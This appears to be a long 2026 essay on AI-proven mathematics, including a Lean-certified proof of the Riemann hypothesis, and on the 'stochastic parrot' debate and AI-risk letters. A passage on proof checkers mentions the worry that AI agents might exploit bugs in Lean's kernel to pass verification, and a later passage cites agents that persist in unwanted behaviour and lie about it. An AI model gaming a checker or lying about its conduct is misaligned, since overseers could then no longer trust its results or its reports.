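In July 2025, several language models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Live Science reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think finished well within the four-and-a-half-hour time limit and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. But olympiad problems have known answers, so these scores didn't necessarily mean that models could contribute to research, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) points out.

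In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set a test closer to research. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) posed ten questions from their own work, whose answers they had found but not released. In their own trials, AI models confidently offered a proof for every question. Only two of the proofs were correct, and one of those closely matched an existing proof, according to Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. OpenAI and Google did better with their own systems and may have solved eight between them, at least in part. The organisers ran a stricter second round in June, in which 30 mathematicians graded the answers. At least one of four AI systems solved seven of the ten problems, according to Johnson (2026), in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*.

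Solutions to famous problems followed within months. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, showing that the equations of fluid flow can give infinite speeds. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI wrote the whole result in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. On 6 October, the company released 722 papers on 372 open problems. One proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies, under the usual assumptions, that for many optimisation problems no fast program can do even slightly better than the standard approximate methods. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

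### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann's conjecture of 1859 is about how regularly prime numbers occur. Near a large number x, roughly one number in every ln x is prime, which gives a prediction for π(n), the number of primes up to n:

π(n) ≈ ∫₂ⁿ dx / ln x

For n = 1,000,000, the formula predicts about 78,627 primes and there are 78,498, so it is off by 129. The Riemann hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than √n, which is 1,000 here. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) explains that one of OpenAI's October papers had already proved a weaker limit of roughly n^(7/8). For n = 10²⁴, this weaker limit allows an error of about 10²¹, while the Riemann hypothesis allows only about 10¹².

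Alpöge had planned since his student days to work on the problem decades later, and had tried to learn every tool he might need. Borretti (2026), in *Re: Riemann*, quotes this part of his statement, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes his account of the work. The proof builds on an argument by Stepanov that proves a version of the hypothesis with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument relies on multiplicity, the number of times a root of a polynomial repeats, which one can find by differentiating. Whole numbers cannot be differentiated, so the method had no obvious counterpart for ordinary primes.

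Alpöge thought of combining two quite different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he found the right setting for them in the real problem. This led him and Claude to theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. They applied these in a chain, with each link imitating multiplicity. For a sum over prime powers up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X links, a length Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

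His timeline begins on 6 October, with a related result from OpenAI, and ends on 16 November. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without a readable paper. He had said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but on 23 November he said this was a joke and that he finds large numbers hilarious, according to Le Fil IA's *« C’était une blague »* (2026). He also admitted that the code was full of junk.

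The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. They used four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published eight days before the release:

- The formal statement has to mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib, Lean's library of formal mathematics, already contained a statement that experts had vetted.
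- The code has to compile. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
- The code has to prove that statement and not some easier one. Two independent tools confirmed that it does.
- The proof has to be valid and must not exploit a bug in the software. Several independently written checkers accepted it.

The last criterion had become more important during the year. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step of a proof. Some people wondered whether an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a proof. Breitner had therefore just written a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. It was one of two such checkers the community used.

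Rubinstein ran separate checks covering nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems, found no errors, and confirmed that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). On 25 November, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of its original length. The shorter version also passed Rubinstein's checks.

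### What a proof checker rules out

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson announced the news under an ironic headline, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). So many people took it as an insult to language models that he added a note laughing about it. The joke works because nobody expects a parrot to prove anything. The headline is incomplete as an argument against the 2021 paper, because the proof does not contradict all of the paper's claims.

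It contradicts the claim that readers supply the coherence of generated text, but that claim still described many answers in the First Proof challenge well. Experts soon began to question proofs that had looked credible. In *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Howlett (2026) reports that models would cite a published theorem as if it were stronger than it is, or bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. Abouzaid said one would almost think that no human who knew what the words meant could make such errors. A mathematician who assumed that a proof's author knew the subject could easily miss them, as Bender and colleagues would expect.

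A proof checker works without any assumptions about the author. It goes through the proof one step at a time and accepts a step only if a fixed rule allows it, given the axioms and earlier steps. It can't fill gaps from context or general knowledge, so it rejects a proof that leaves something out. The parts of Alpöge and Claude's proof that the result depends on therefore have to fit together, and a reader can't have supplied that coherence.

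The Unique Games proof is an even clearer case. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, read OpenAI's paper the night it came out. Her husband recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) that it felt to her like the work of someone on psychedelics, and that she found much of it unclear and many of the citations irrelevant. But the result has a Lean certificate. Bender and colleagues were explaining why text with no coherence of its own seems coherent to a reader. Here the argument was valid even though an expert found the text close to incoherent.

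Lean checks only form. Its rules apply to strings of symbols, whatever anyone means by them, so a valid proof can't establish that Claude had a communicative intent or referred to numbers, and no proof could establish meaning as Bender and Koller define it. The claim that coherence exists only in the eye of the beholder is separate from that definition. Bender says that the phrase "stochastic parrot" is a description and can't be disproved, but a checker can test the coherence claim, and it is false for these proofs.

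The argument applies only to results that a proof checker has verified. When OpenAI released its October papers, 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Leech and colleagues counted three withdrawals and 14 repairs within four days. By late November, according to Aaronson, several results without Lean certificates had been retracted, but no result with a certificate had been.

A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to the written proof. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but readers have to judge the written proof without its help.

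### Selecting rare successes

A checker can also make a weak program look capable. If a program writes a million proofs and publishes the one that passes, that proof is valid, but most of the credit seems to belong to the checker. Marcus makes a version of this objection in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026). He calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but compares it to IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997 by brute force and had few uses outside chess.

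Some of the evidence supports him. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to its model and published results on 372, or 9%. It says 63% of those are full solutions, or about 6% of the problems posed. It released the prompts for only ten of the proofs, with short summaries of what the model had tried. Anyone who judges the model by the published papers will therefore overestimate how often it succeeds.

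But a low success rate does not mean that the models searched blindly. Leech and colleagues estimate that an average result took between 1 and 20 million tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10 billion possible pairs of tokens, and 20 million tokens could write out only a thousandth of them. The proofs run to dozens or hundreds of pages. A search this small can succeed only if the model's attempts are already very good, and the quality of those attempts is what needs explaining. Some results took far more computing. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes, for example, but no feasible number of agents could try more than a negligible share of all possible proofs.

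The checker makes the search much easier because it can reject a bad step before the model builds on it, but it can't identify which intermediate results are worth proving. Mathematicians also throw away most of their attempts, and we usually still credit them with the proofs they find.

If AI were mainly searching and filtering, one might expect it to do best at finding counterexamples, because a single example can disprove a general claim and a program can often generate and test candidates quickly. OpenAI's first famous result was a counterexample. In May 2026, its model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart.

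OpenAI's October release does not fit this pattern. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among its 372 results, or 21%. This is imperfect evidence about method, since trial and error can produce a general proof and building a counterexample may require a whole theory. But it rules out the simple explanation that the model succeeded mainly by searching for counterexamples.

The First Proof results are also hard to explain by selection. The organisers chose the problems before anyone knew which ones a model could solve. Four systems together solved seven out of ten in June, which is a high rate for research questions, though each system may have solved fewer on its own.

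### How much did people steer?

Marcus also objects that Claude did not prove the Riemann hypothesis alone. He describes a collaboration driven by a brilliant mathematician, and doubts that current AI could have managed the proof without one. He quotes the AI researcher Christian Szegedy, who said that Alpöge had made all the right choices at the right time. Claude also relied on Mathlib, which contains over two million lines of mathematics that hundreds or perhaps thousands of people formalised over years. Marcus doubts that the method will transfer to medicine or business, where nothing comparable to Mathlib exists and results are much harder to verify.

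He is right about Alpöge, who says he chose the line of attack and found the right setting for it. Almost everything known about who did what comes from Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude. Still, Alpöge gives Claude credit that he could have claimed for himself on the most famous problem in his field.

Many of the other proofs involved much less human guidance. Torres cites Konstantin Kakaes, who contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results in *Quanta*, most of which came from a single prompt. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told Johnson that the May result on Erdős's conjecture came from a general model, without human input. For First Proof's second round, the organisers required any company with an unreleased model to let them run it themselves, because they could not tell how much people had helped in the first round.

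Guidance also explains less than it seems to, since an expert who suggests a direction to a colleague still depends on the colleague to see what to do with it. No amount of guidance would get a proof out of an n-gram model or a phone keyboard, because neither can turn a suggestion into a long chain of valid steps. Claude did this, and according to Alpöge it also contributed one of the most surprising ideas. "Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis" is misleading about credit, but Claude contributed more than the parrot analogy can explain.

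Marcus's point about other fields is stronger. No program can check each sentence of medical advice, for example, so the proofs are limited evidence about its reliability.

### Recombining known methods

Another reply is that the models only recombined what mathematicians had already done. Much of the evidence for this comes from mathematicians who admire the results. The Riemann proof derives from Stepanov's argument, and the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told *Quanta* that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The weaker October theorem about the primes came from a paper that describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

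The mathematician Roman Sauer gives a more personal example in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). His favourite trick is to replace one kind of geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. OpenAI's solutions to two almost unrelated problems used this trick and two papers that had developed it. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative" and said he was stunned.

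He also recalled a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. If it is creative for Sauer to reuse a trick somewhere unexpected, it is hard to see why a model doing the same should count as parroting. Bender and colleagues described language models as stitching together sequences of words according to how they usually combine. But two mathematical methods usually fail to combine, and making them work together takes an argument that nobody has written down.

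Some of the results also contain new parts. Moshkovitz found that the Unique Games proof uses a completely new code, a way of encoding information so that a simple test reveals errors. It was neither of the two codes she would have expected, and she called it "alien craziness". In First Proof's second round, one model impressed the referees with a different strategy from that of the mathematicians who had set the problem. In February, by contrast, Abouzaid thought the correct solutions had the flavour of 19th-century mathematics.

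Two days after the Riemann proof came out, Marcus wrote that he had heard of no new techniques in it. That was too soon to judge 17 million lines, and the chain of theta lifts that Alpöge described may be a new technique.

In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (2026), Häggström describes a colleague who denied that AI is creative because no AI has posed a question as deep as Riemann's. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts. He adds that a question takes years to earn a reputation for depth, and that the best models have been capable of independent mathematical research for less than a year.

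The timing makes this test unfair, but the concern behind it has some merit. Bubeck told Johnson in June that the models' weakness was understanding why they are doing what they are doing, because they have no broader agenda. The Riemann hypothesis mattered partly because Riemann saw what was worth asking. A model that only answers other people's questions lacks an important part of mathematical ability, though most mathematicians also spend much of their time on questions others posed.

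### Proofs that nobody understands yet

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede accept that formal proofs are valid but deny that validity is enough. They say a proof gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because other mathematicians can follow its ideas, discuss them and use them elsewhere. Nobody can follow 17 million lines of code, they argue, so people who accept the Riemann hypothesis on this basis are trusting a machine.

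Several mathematicians and computer scientists have made similar objections. The Association for Human Mathematics, in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), objects that no human being can claim to understand the proof, and that it fails to advance understanding as earlier work on the problem did. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) return to an argument they first made with Alan Perlis in 1979. On their view, mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading its proof, criticising it and using it, all of which takes human attention. They warn that hundreds of unread papers will use up that attention and leave a store of "dead logical artifacts".

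Part of the case about trust is weak. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checking program went through the entire proof in 28 minutes, and anyone with a suitable computer can repeat this. That still means trusting software, but human readers can also miss errors. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. An expert had been reading the draft for months, but within about eight hours several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

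The argument about understanding is much stronger. If nobody can explain why the Riemann hypothesis is true, mathematicians have gained a fact but little of the insight they hoped a proof would bring. Aaronson bet on the day of the release that the proof would stand, but he also thinks mathematicians won't be satisfied until they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he expects to take years. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that Terence Tao has warned of "proof overload", with results arriving faster than people can review them.

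But this objection concerns what people have gained and doesn't settle how the model found the proof. It even makes the 2021 account of coherence harder to defend, because if nobody has read the proof through, no reader can have projected coherence onto it.

The lack of understanding may also be temporary. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein had a 265-page guide to the proof, written in the style of classical number theory with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. The guide is unfinished, and reduces the Riemann hypothesis to 13 simpler statements without proving any of them outright. Moshkovitz thought the Unique Games paper was impossible to read without AI. When she asked OpenAI's model Astra what a central part of the construction achieves, it gave her a reasonable answer by combining claims from all over the paper.

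## Does "it only predicts words" rule out understanding?

Someone can accept every proof that Lean has checked and still say that Claude does not understand mathematics, because it only predicts words. The parrot, autocomplete and JPEG comparisons all invite people to infer from how developers trained a system, or from what it outputs, that it lacks something such as understanding.

### Objective, mechanism and ability

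"It only predicts words" describes a language model's training objective, which is what developers scored it on, such as predicting the next token. Without further argument, nothing follows from this about the model's mechanism (what happens inside the trained network when it produces an output) or its resulting abilities, such as adding numbers or proving theorems.

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) compares training with evolution. Evolution selected people for surviving and reproducing, but someone working out a sum is doing arithmetic, not thinking about reproduction. Alexander adds that people learn by prediction too, citing predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience that says the brain constantly predicts what the senses will deliver next and adjusts itself when it is wrong. Neuroscientists disagree about how much of the brain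 this theory explains, but the comparison with evolution does not depend on it.

Alexander's best example of how little the training objective reveals about a model's mechanism is Anthropic's research on how Claude predicts line breaks. A line break is a token, so predicting one is next-token prediction. To do this, the model has to count the characters in the current line and compare the count with the usual line length. As Alexander explains it, a separate feature for each count would take 100 dimensions for lines of 100 characters, while a single number that rises with the count would be too imprecise. The model instead places the counts along a twisting curve in six dimensions, and compares two counts by rotating one curve against another.

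This doesn't show that the mechanism amounts to thinking. Evolution also selected oak trees for reproduction, and they don't do arithmetic. The training objective neither establishes nor rules out thinking, so we have to examine the mechanism or test the model's abilities.

### What the word "just" leaves out

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber compared language models to Play-Doh because developers refine the models for new uses. They contrast Play-Doh with WD-40, a spray made to drive water out of machine parts. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but its makers do not seem to have changed the formula for that purpose, so on this view it is still just a water displacer.

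Under this argument, what a model is depends on its training history. GPT-3 could give reasonable advice about bears while it was still a base model, but by this reasoning it was a mere word predictor that happened to give good advice. That distinction makes little difference to someone who needs the advice.

They also argue that next-token prediction doesn't fully explain a model's output. They compare it to the "gene's eye view" of evolution, held by some biologists, in which natural selection acts only on genes. Some genes spread by making extra copies of themselves, which disrupts the rest of the genome. To explain the damage, a biologist also has to describe the genome as a working whole. Similarly, "it adds one token at a time" explains how a model assembles a paragraph but not why the paragraph answers the question. Explaining that requires describing the relations among words that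 the model has learned.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict the next token, so next-token prediction can't explain why the first can answer questions about pitchers of the 1970s but not about how to whisk an egg. Their training text explains this difference, but training text doesn't explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, since the model doesn't use the method people describe on the Web.

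In a February 2024 talk, *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, Aaronson called this way of arguing "Justaism". Its followers say that GPT is "justa" next-token predictor, function approximator, gigantic autocomplete or stochastic parrot, and assume that large conclusions about the future of AI follow. Aaronson objects that they confuse whether AI will match or surpass people at every task with whether it will ever "truly think". A person could consistently answer yes to either question and no to the other. When someone wrote on his blog that GPT only seems to interpret sentences and learn, he replied that in that case it would only seem to change civilisation.

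He also complained that sceptics keep moving the goalposts, from chess to Go to a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He had bet a friend $100 that AI would win the gold by 2026. Language models reached that standard in July 2025.

Aaronson is right that a machine could transform the economy without being conscious. But many people who ask whether a model understands something mean a kind of understanding that affects behaviour. They want to know, for example, whether a model that solves a problem could still solve it after the wording changes. Answering that requires experiments, and failures count as evidence against understanding.

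### Two ways to explain a mind away

In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues examine two general strategies for denying that language models have mental states or abilities. Two of the four researchers, including Keeling, work at Google.

They call one the robustness strategy, and explain it with a student who does well on a tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on anyone else's. The tutor would suspect that the student had cheated or memorised the answers. Applied to a model, the reasoning is:

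1. If a model has an ability, it should succeed at every type of task for which that ability is enough.
2. It fails at one of them.
3. So we should be less confident that it has the ability.

Apple's puzzle experiments used this strategy. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues accept that it can provide evidence, but argue that failures often have other explanations. For example, language models used to miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry", but this had more to do with their input than their reasoning, because they received the word as tokens such as "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters.

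People also have predictable lapses. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah. Models made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says of the injured son, "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models gave this answer even when people rewrote the riddle so that the mother died.

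The strategy also requires a decision about what the ability is. A language model may have no beliefs if having one includes the discomfort people usually feel when evidence contradicts it, but even a chess computer has beliefs if choosing between actions according to the situation is enough. Testers face a similar problem with memorisation, because nobody has established how much a new question has to differ from the training text.

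These are good reasons not to conclude too much from one failure, but anyone can invent an excuse after the fact, so an excuse is useful only if we can test a prediction that follows from it. If tokens cause the miscounting, for example, putting spaces between the letters should help. The Moses comparison is also rather generous to the models, since most people who read the altered riddle carefully would see that the surgeon could be the father.

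The other strategy, which Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues call etiological, appeals to how a model came to be or how it works. One version holds that training already explains the model's behaviour, so there is no need to attribute a mind to it. They reply that this works only if the two explanations compete and the one that doesn't mention a mind is better. Often they don't compete. A neuroscientist can explain why someone reaches for a glass by describing neurons, a friend can explain it by saying the person is thirsty, and both can be right. Likewise, completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both a next-token task and an exercise in logic.

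They also deny that the explanation from training is better. It is simpler, but it fits anything a model might write, so they say it predicts nothing. By contrast, if a model can work out what people believe, we can predict that it will pass new tests of that ability.

Training does explain some of a model's behaviour, provided that someone derives a specific prediction from it, so dismissing it as an explanation is a mistake. McCoy and colleagues predicted from the training objective that models would decode improbable messages less accurately than probable ones, and then found this in GPT-4 and o1.

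The other version of the etiological strategy is to argue that a language model's training makes it impossible for the model to have a mind. Bender and colleagues argued this way when they denied that a language model could have any representation of its reader's state of mind. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues answer that a model could learn to represent people's intentions while predicting what they write, or while learning which answers they prefer. This defeats the claim of impossibility, though it doesn't show that any model has learned to represent intentions.

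"Modest inflationism" is the view that we may attribute some mental states to language models but not others. On one established account, a belief is an internal state that represents something as being the case and helps to cause behaviour in the right way. A model could have such a state without feeling anything. Modest inflationism requires much more caution about attributing consciousness.

They start from a presumption in favour of minds and support it with a remark by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. If we had written to a pen friend all our lives, we would conclude that they had a mind without needing to meet them, so it would be arbitrary to change our view only because the friend turned out to be a machine. But a person's letters are good evidence of a mind partly because we know of no way to write them without one. Training on the letters of millions of people might make that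 possible, so the presumption should be weaker for a language model.

### Seven claims under one name

Much of the argument is hard to settle because people mean different things by "stochastic parrot". *Hunting undead stochastic parrots* separates seven claims and gives a verdict on each. The last column of the table gives verdicts that fit the evidence better than the paper's.

| Reading | What it claims | The essay's verdict | A better verdict |
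|---|---|---|---|
| Markovian | Models only follow statistics about which tokens come after which | Dead | False if it means a table of counts |
| Optimization artifact | Their competence is brittle and will fail in new conditions | Ill or dead | Open, but much weaker than in 2021 |
| Unreasoning | Their internal process is the wrong kind for reasoning | Ill or dead | Open |
| Frozen | They can't really update their beliefs | Dead | Partly true |
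| Teleological | They have no goals | Ill | Open |
| Social | They can't answer for what they say, so they don't really reason | Unkillable | Untestable |
| Spiritual | They lack consciousness, a soul or some other non-computational ingredient | Unkillable | Partly untestable |

The essay states flatly that language models are not Markovian. But in a Markov process, the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state, and if the state is all the text a model can take into account, a language model qualifies. The statistician Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, calls language models high-order Markov chains and is amazed that Markov models can do so much. The description is correct, but it doesn't make them simple. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and room for 100,000 tokens of text, the number of possible full-length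 states is:

100,000^100,000 = 10^500,000

No table could list the probabilities for that many states, so the network has to calculate them. The essay is right that the model doesn't look up counts, but wrong to reject the term.

The essay is also too quick to dismiss the objection that a model's knowledge is frozen. It points out that a model can use information from the current conversation, and that products can store notes outside the model. But as Lin explains, a model's weights normally stay fixed after deployment, so it learns nothing permanent from a conversation. A user who corrects a model in one conversation may have to correct it again in the next, unless the product has saved the correction. The essay also cites a recent dissertation as seeming to eliminate the problem, but a commenter who had skimmed it thought it was mainly about generating training text and automating research,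 and suggested other papers that fit the claim better.

Interpretability research is so far too narrow to support the essay's assertion that it has refuted many of the sceptics' claims about reasoning. Marcus holds that reasoning requires explicit operations on symbols, and a few traced examples can't show whether a large model performs anything equivalent.

The last category groups too much together. Nobody can test for a soul, but scientists and philosophers can investigate whether consciousness requires a body or living tissue. One of the essay's readers also noticed that it leaves out grounding, the main subject of the octopus argument.

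The essay uses AI researcher Andrew Critch's term "conflationary alliance" for people who agree on a phrase but mean different things by it. A critic who loses the argument about brittleness can switch to accountability without admitting the change. Defenders of language models can refute the Markovian reading of "stochastic parrot" and then claim to have refuted the whole analogy.

### Libraries, markets and a word ledger

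The best deflationary accounts don't depend on language models being bad at their tasks. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan has urged people to describe the models carefully. In 2024 remarks that Grzankowski, Downes and Forber quote, he calls next-token prediction "an engineering fact" about what a language model does. He finds it noteworthy that such prediction is enough to solve reasoning problems the model has not seen before.

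Shanahan already accepts that prediction can produce results such as a new proof, so a new proof doesn't count against his description. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues cite him in connection with the argument that conscious experience requires a body. On that argument, good text would not show that a model is conscious, however much of it the model produced, though the argument might not rule out consciousness in a system that perceived and acted through a body.

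In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues propose that language models belong with writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. The price of a product condenses many facts about how people make it and how much they want it, and a buyer can act on the price without knowing those facts. A language model similarly condenses what people have written, and can also rearrange it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter draws on thousands of earlier applicants and on the workers who rated the model's answers.

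This account is deflationary about what the models are, but not about their importance. Farrell and colleagues point out that cheaper printing helped bring about the Enlightenment and the French Revolution.

Farrell and colleagues also say that a model would count as an intelligent agent only if it could do what people and other animals do: perceive and act on a changing world, build new models of it, revise them as evidence comes in, and form new goals. They see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not do this, but in March 2025 they thought all such systems were very far from it and that making language models larger would not help.

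GPT-6 Astra's notes on the games in ARC-AGI-3 have since provided some of this evidence. They suggest that it was building and revising a model, though of a very small world. It also had to discover the goal of each game, but it did not decide to play, so Farrell and colleagues still have a good case on forming new goals.

The account is less convincing when it treats transmitting culture and being an agent as mutually exclusive. A historian does both, so showing that a language model transmits culture doesn't show that it does nothing else. Language models have also proved conjectures that were left open in the writing they learned from, which no library has done.

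Shalizi, one of the four, writes more bluntly on his own website that these models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, do not reason or plan, and do not even have goals in the way a thermostat does. He adds that the argument for treating them as cultural technologies does not depend on the details of how they work inside. But whether a model plans depends partly on those details, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was planning in at least a modest sense when it chose its rhyme before writing the line.

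In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Farrell and Shalizi call it a "category error" to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. This claim is harder to test than the *Science* article's list of abilities, because nothing a language model does can refute a claim about categories. They also acknowledge that it is often unclear how a model represents things internally, which is a reason to be less certain about what those representations can't amount to.

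*In defense of stochastic parrots* (Riley, 2026) describes a model as consulting a "statistical word ledger" to guess what text should follow. Benjamin Riley, a critic of AI in schools, calls this description overly simple but defensible. He argues that "stochastic" fits the guessing and that "parrot" fits because there is no conscious creature inside the servers. He tells fellow sceptics to stop denying that the models are useful, since millions of people find them so. But he objects that students use them to avoid the effort through which people learn.

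Riley's argument about schools is good and doesn't need the metaphor, because a chatbot that understood the homework perfectly would be an even more tempting way to avoid doing it. His defence of the metaphor is weaker. The 2021 definition was not about the absence of consciousness, and a ledger suggests stored entries, but a model has no room to store most of its training text.

In a footnote, Riley grants that newer training methods have improved the models in ways he would not have predicted, but he says their input and output are still language and declines to argue the point. That is true, but it is also true of two mathematicians talking on the telephone, so it doesn't rule out understanding. If no evidence about training or mechanism could change his mind, he is using the metaphor to express a view about how to regard the models, and it can't settle how they work.

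### More than a predictor, but how much more?

Showing that a model is more than a predictor doesn't show that it has a mind. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They think this requires both internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act. They conclude that the evidence for internal representations is strong, and Othello-GPT is one of their main examples.

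They leave the question about action open. If a model really wants something, it should pursue it consistently across situations, and its behaviour shouldn't change with every rewording of the prompt. They found the behaviour of models in simple games suggestive but not decisive. Models now work on tasks for much longer than they did in 2024, so there is far more behaviour to examine, but the test is still sensible. *Hunting undead stochastic parrots* cites agents that persist in unwanted behaviour and lie about it. This is relevant evidence, but such behaviour in some settings doesn't establish a stable goal in all of them.

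A model that does more than "just" predict the next token may still lack skill, goals and experience. Othello-GPT keeps track of the board, but its training games consisted of random legal moves, so it never learned to play well, and nothing suggests that it wants to win or experiences the game.

Consciousness is harder to establish than representations or goals, because what a model writes about its own experience is poor evidence. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, who resist most attempts to explain minds away, accept that training plausibly explains such reports completely. People have written a lot about how it feels to be sad, so a model can learn to write "I feel sad" whether or not it feels anything.

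## The 2023 pause letter and the claim that AI risk is hype

People have also used these comparisons to make a political argument. If a language model only mimics, they say, nobody needs to fear that AI will escape human control, and those who warn of it are spreading hype. The argument became prominent in March 2023, in a dispute over an open letter that cited the parrots paper.

### The letter and the reply

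In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to human survival, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not agree on this quickly. More than 31,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Some early signatures were fake, including those of Yann LeCun and Xi Jinping, as PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports.

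During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. The letter also called for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on AI-generated media, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research. The risks it listed ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to "nonhuman minds" that might one day replace humanity.

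The letter cites the parrots paper in a note to its first sentence, which says that AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity". In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answers complaints from several cited researchers by saying that a citation means they endorse that sentence, not the whole letter. This answer doesn't work for the parrots paper, because although it warns of serious risks, its authors deny that language models have anything like human-competitive intelligence.

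On 31 March, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) published a joint reply. They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarks, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They blamed longtermism, the view that we should give heavy weight to the interests of people in the far future, for drawing attention away from three existing harms: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

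Gebru and colleagues wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs, label machine-made media, and answer for their products' output. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, such as migrants at automated borders and artists whose work companies had taken. They were appalled that a footnote in the letter listed eugenics, alongside human cloning, as only "potentially catastrophic".

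The two sets of demands overlap more than the tone of the reply suggests, since both include watermarks and legal responsibility for companies. Gebru and colleagues also go too far in saying that the letter addresses none of the harms already under way. The letter raises concerns about propaganda and jobs, and says that unelected technology leaders must not make such decisions. But it doesn't mention the workers who label data or the artists. The main disagreement was over whether regulators should watch the power of future models or the current conduct of companies.

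Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another of the cited researchers, took a position between these two. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), she and Benjamin Bucknall argued that existing AI could make other threats to human survival worse, for example by influencing decisions about climate change or nuclear war. She told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to do this. On her view, AI could therefore pose an existential risk even if all language models were stochastic parrots.

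### The argument written out

On 30 May 2023, more than 350 researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories.

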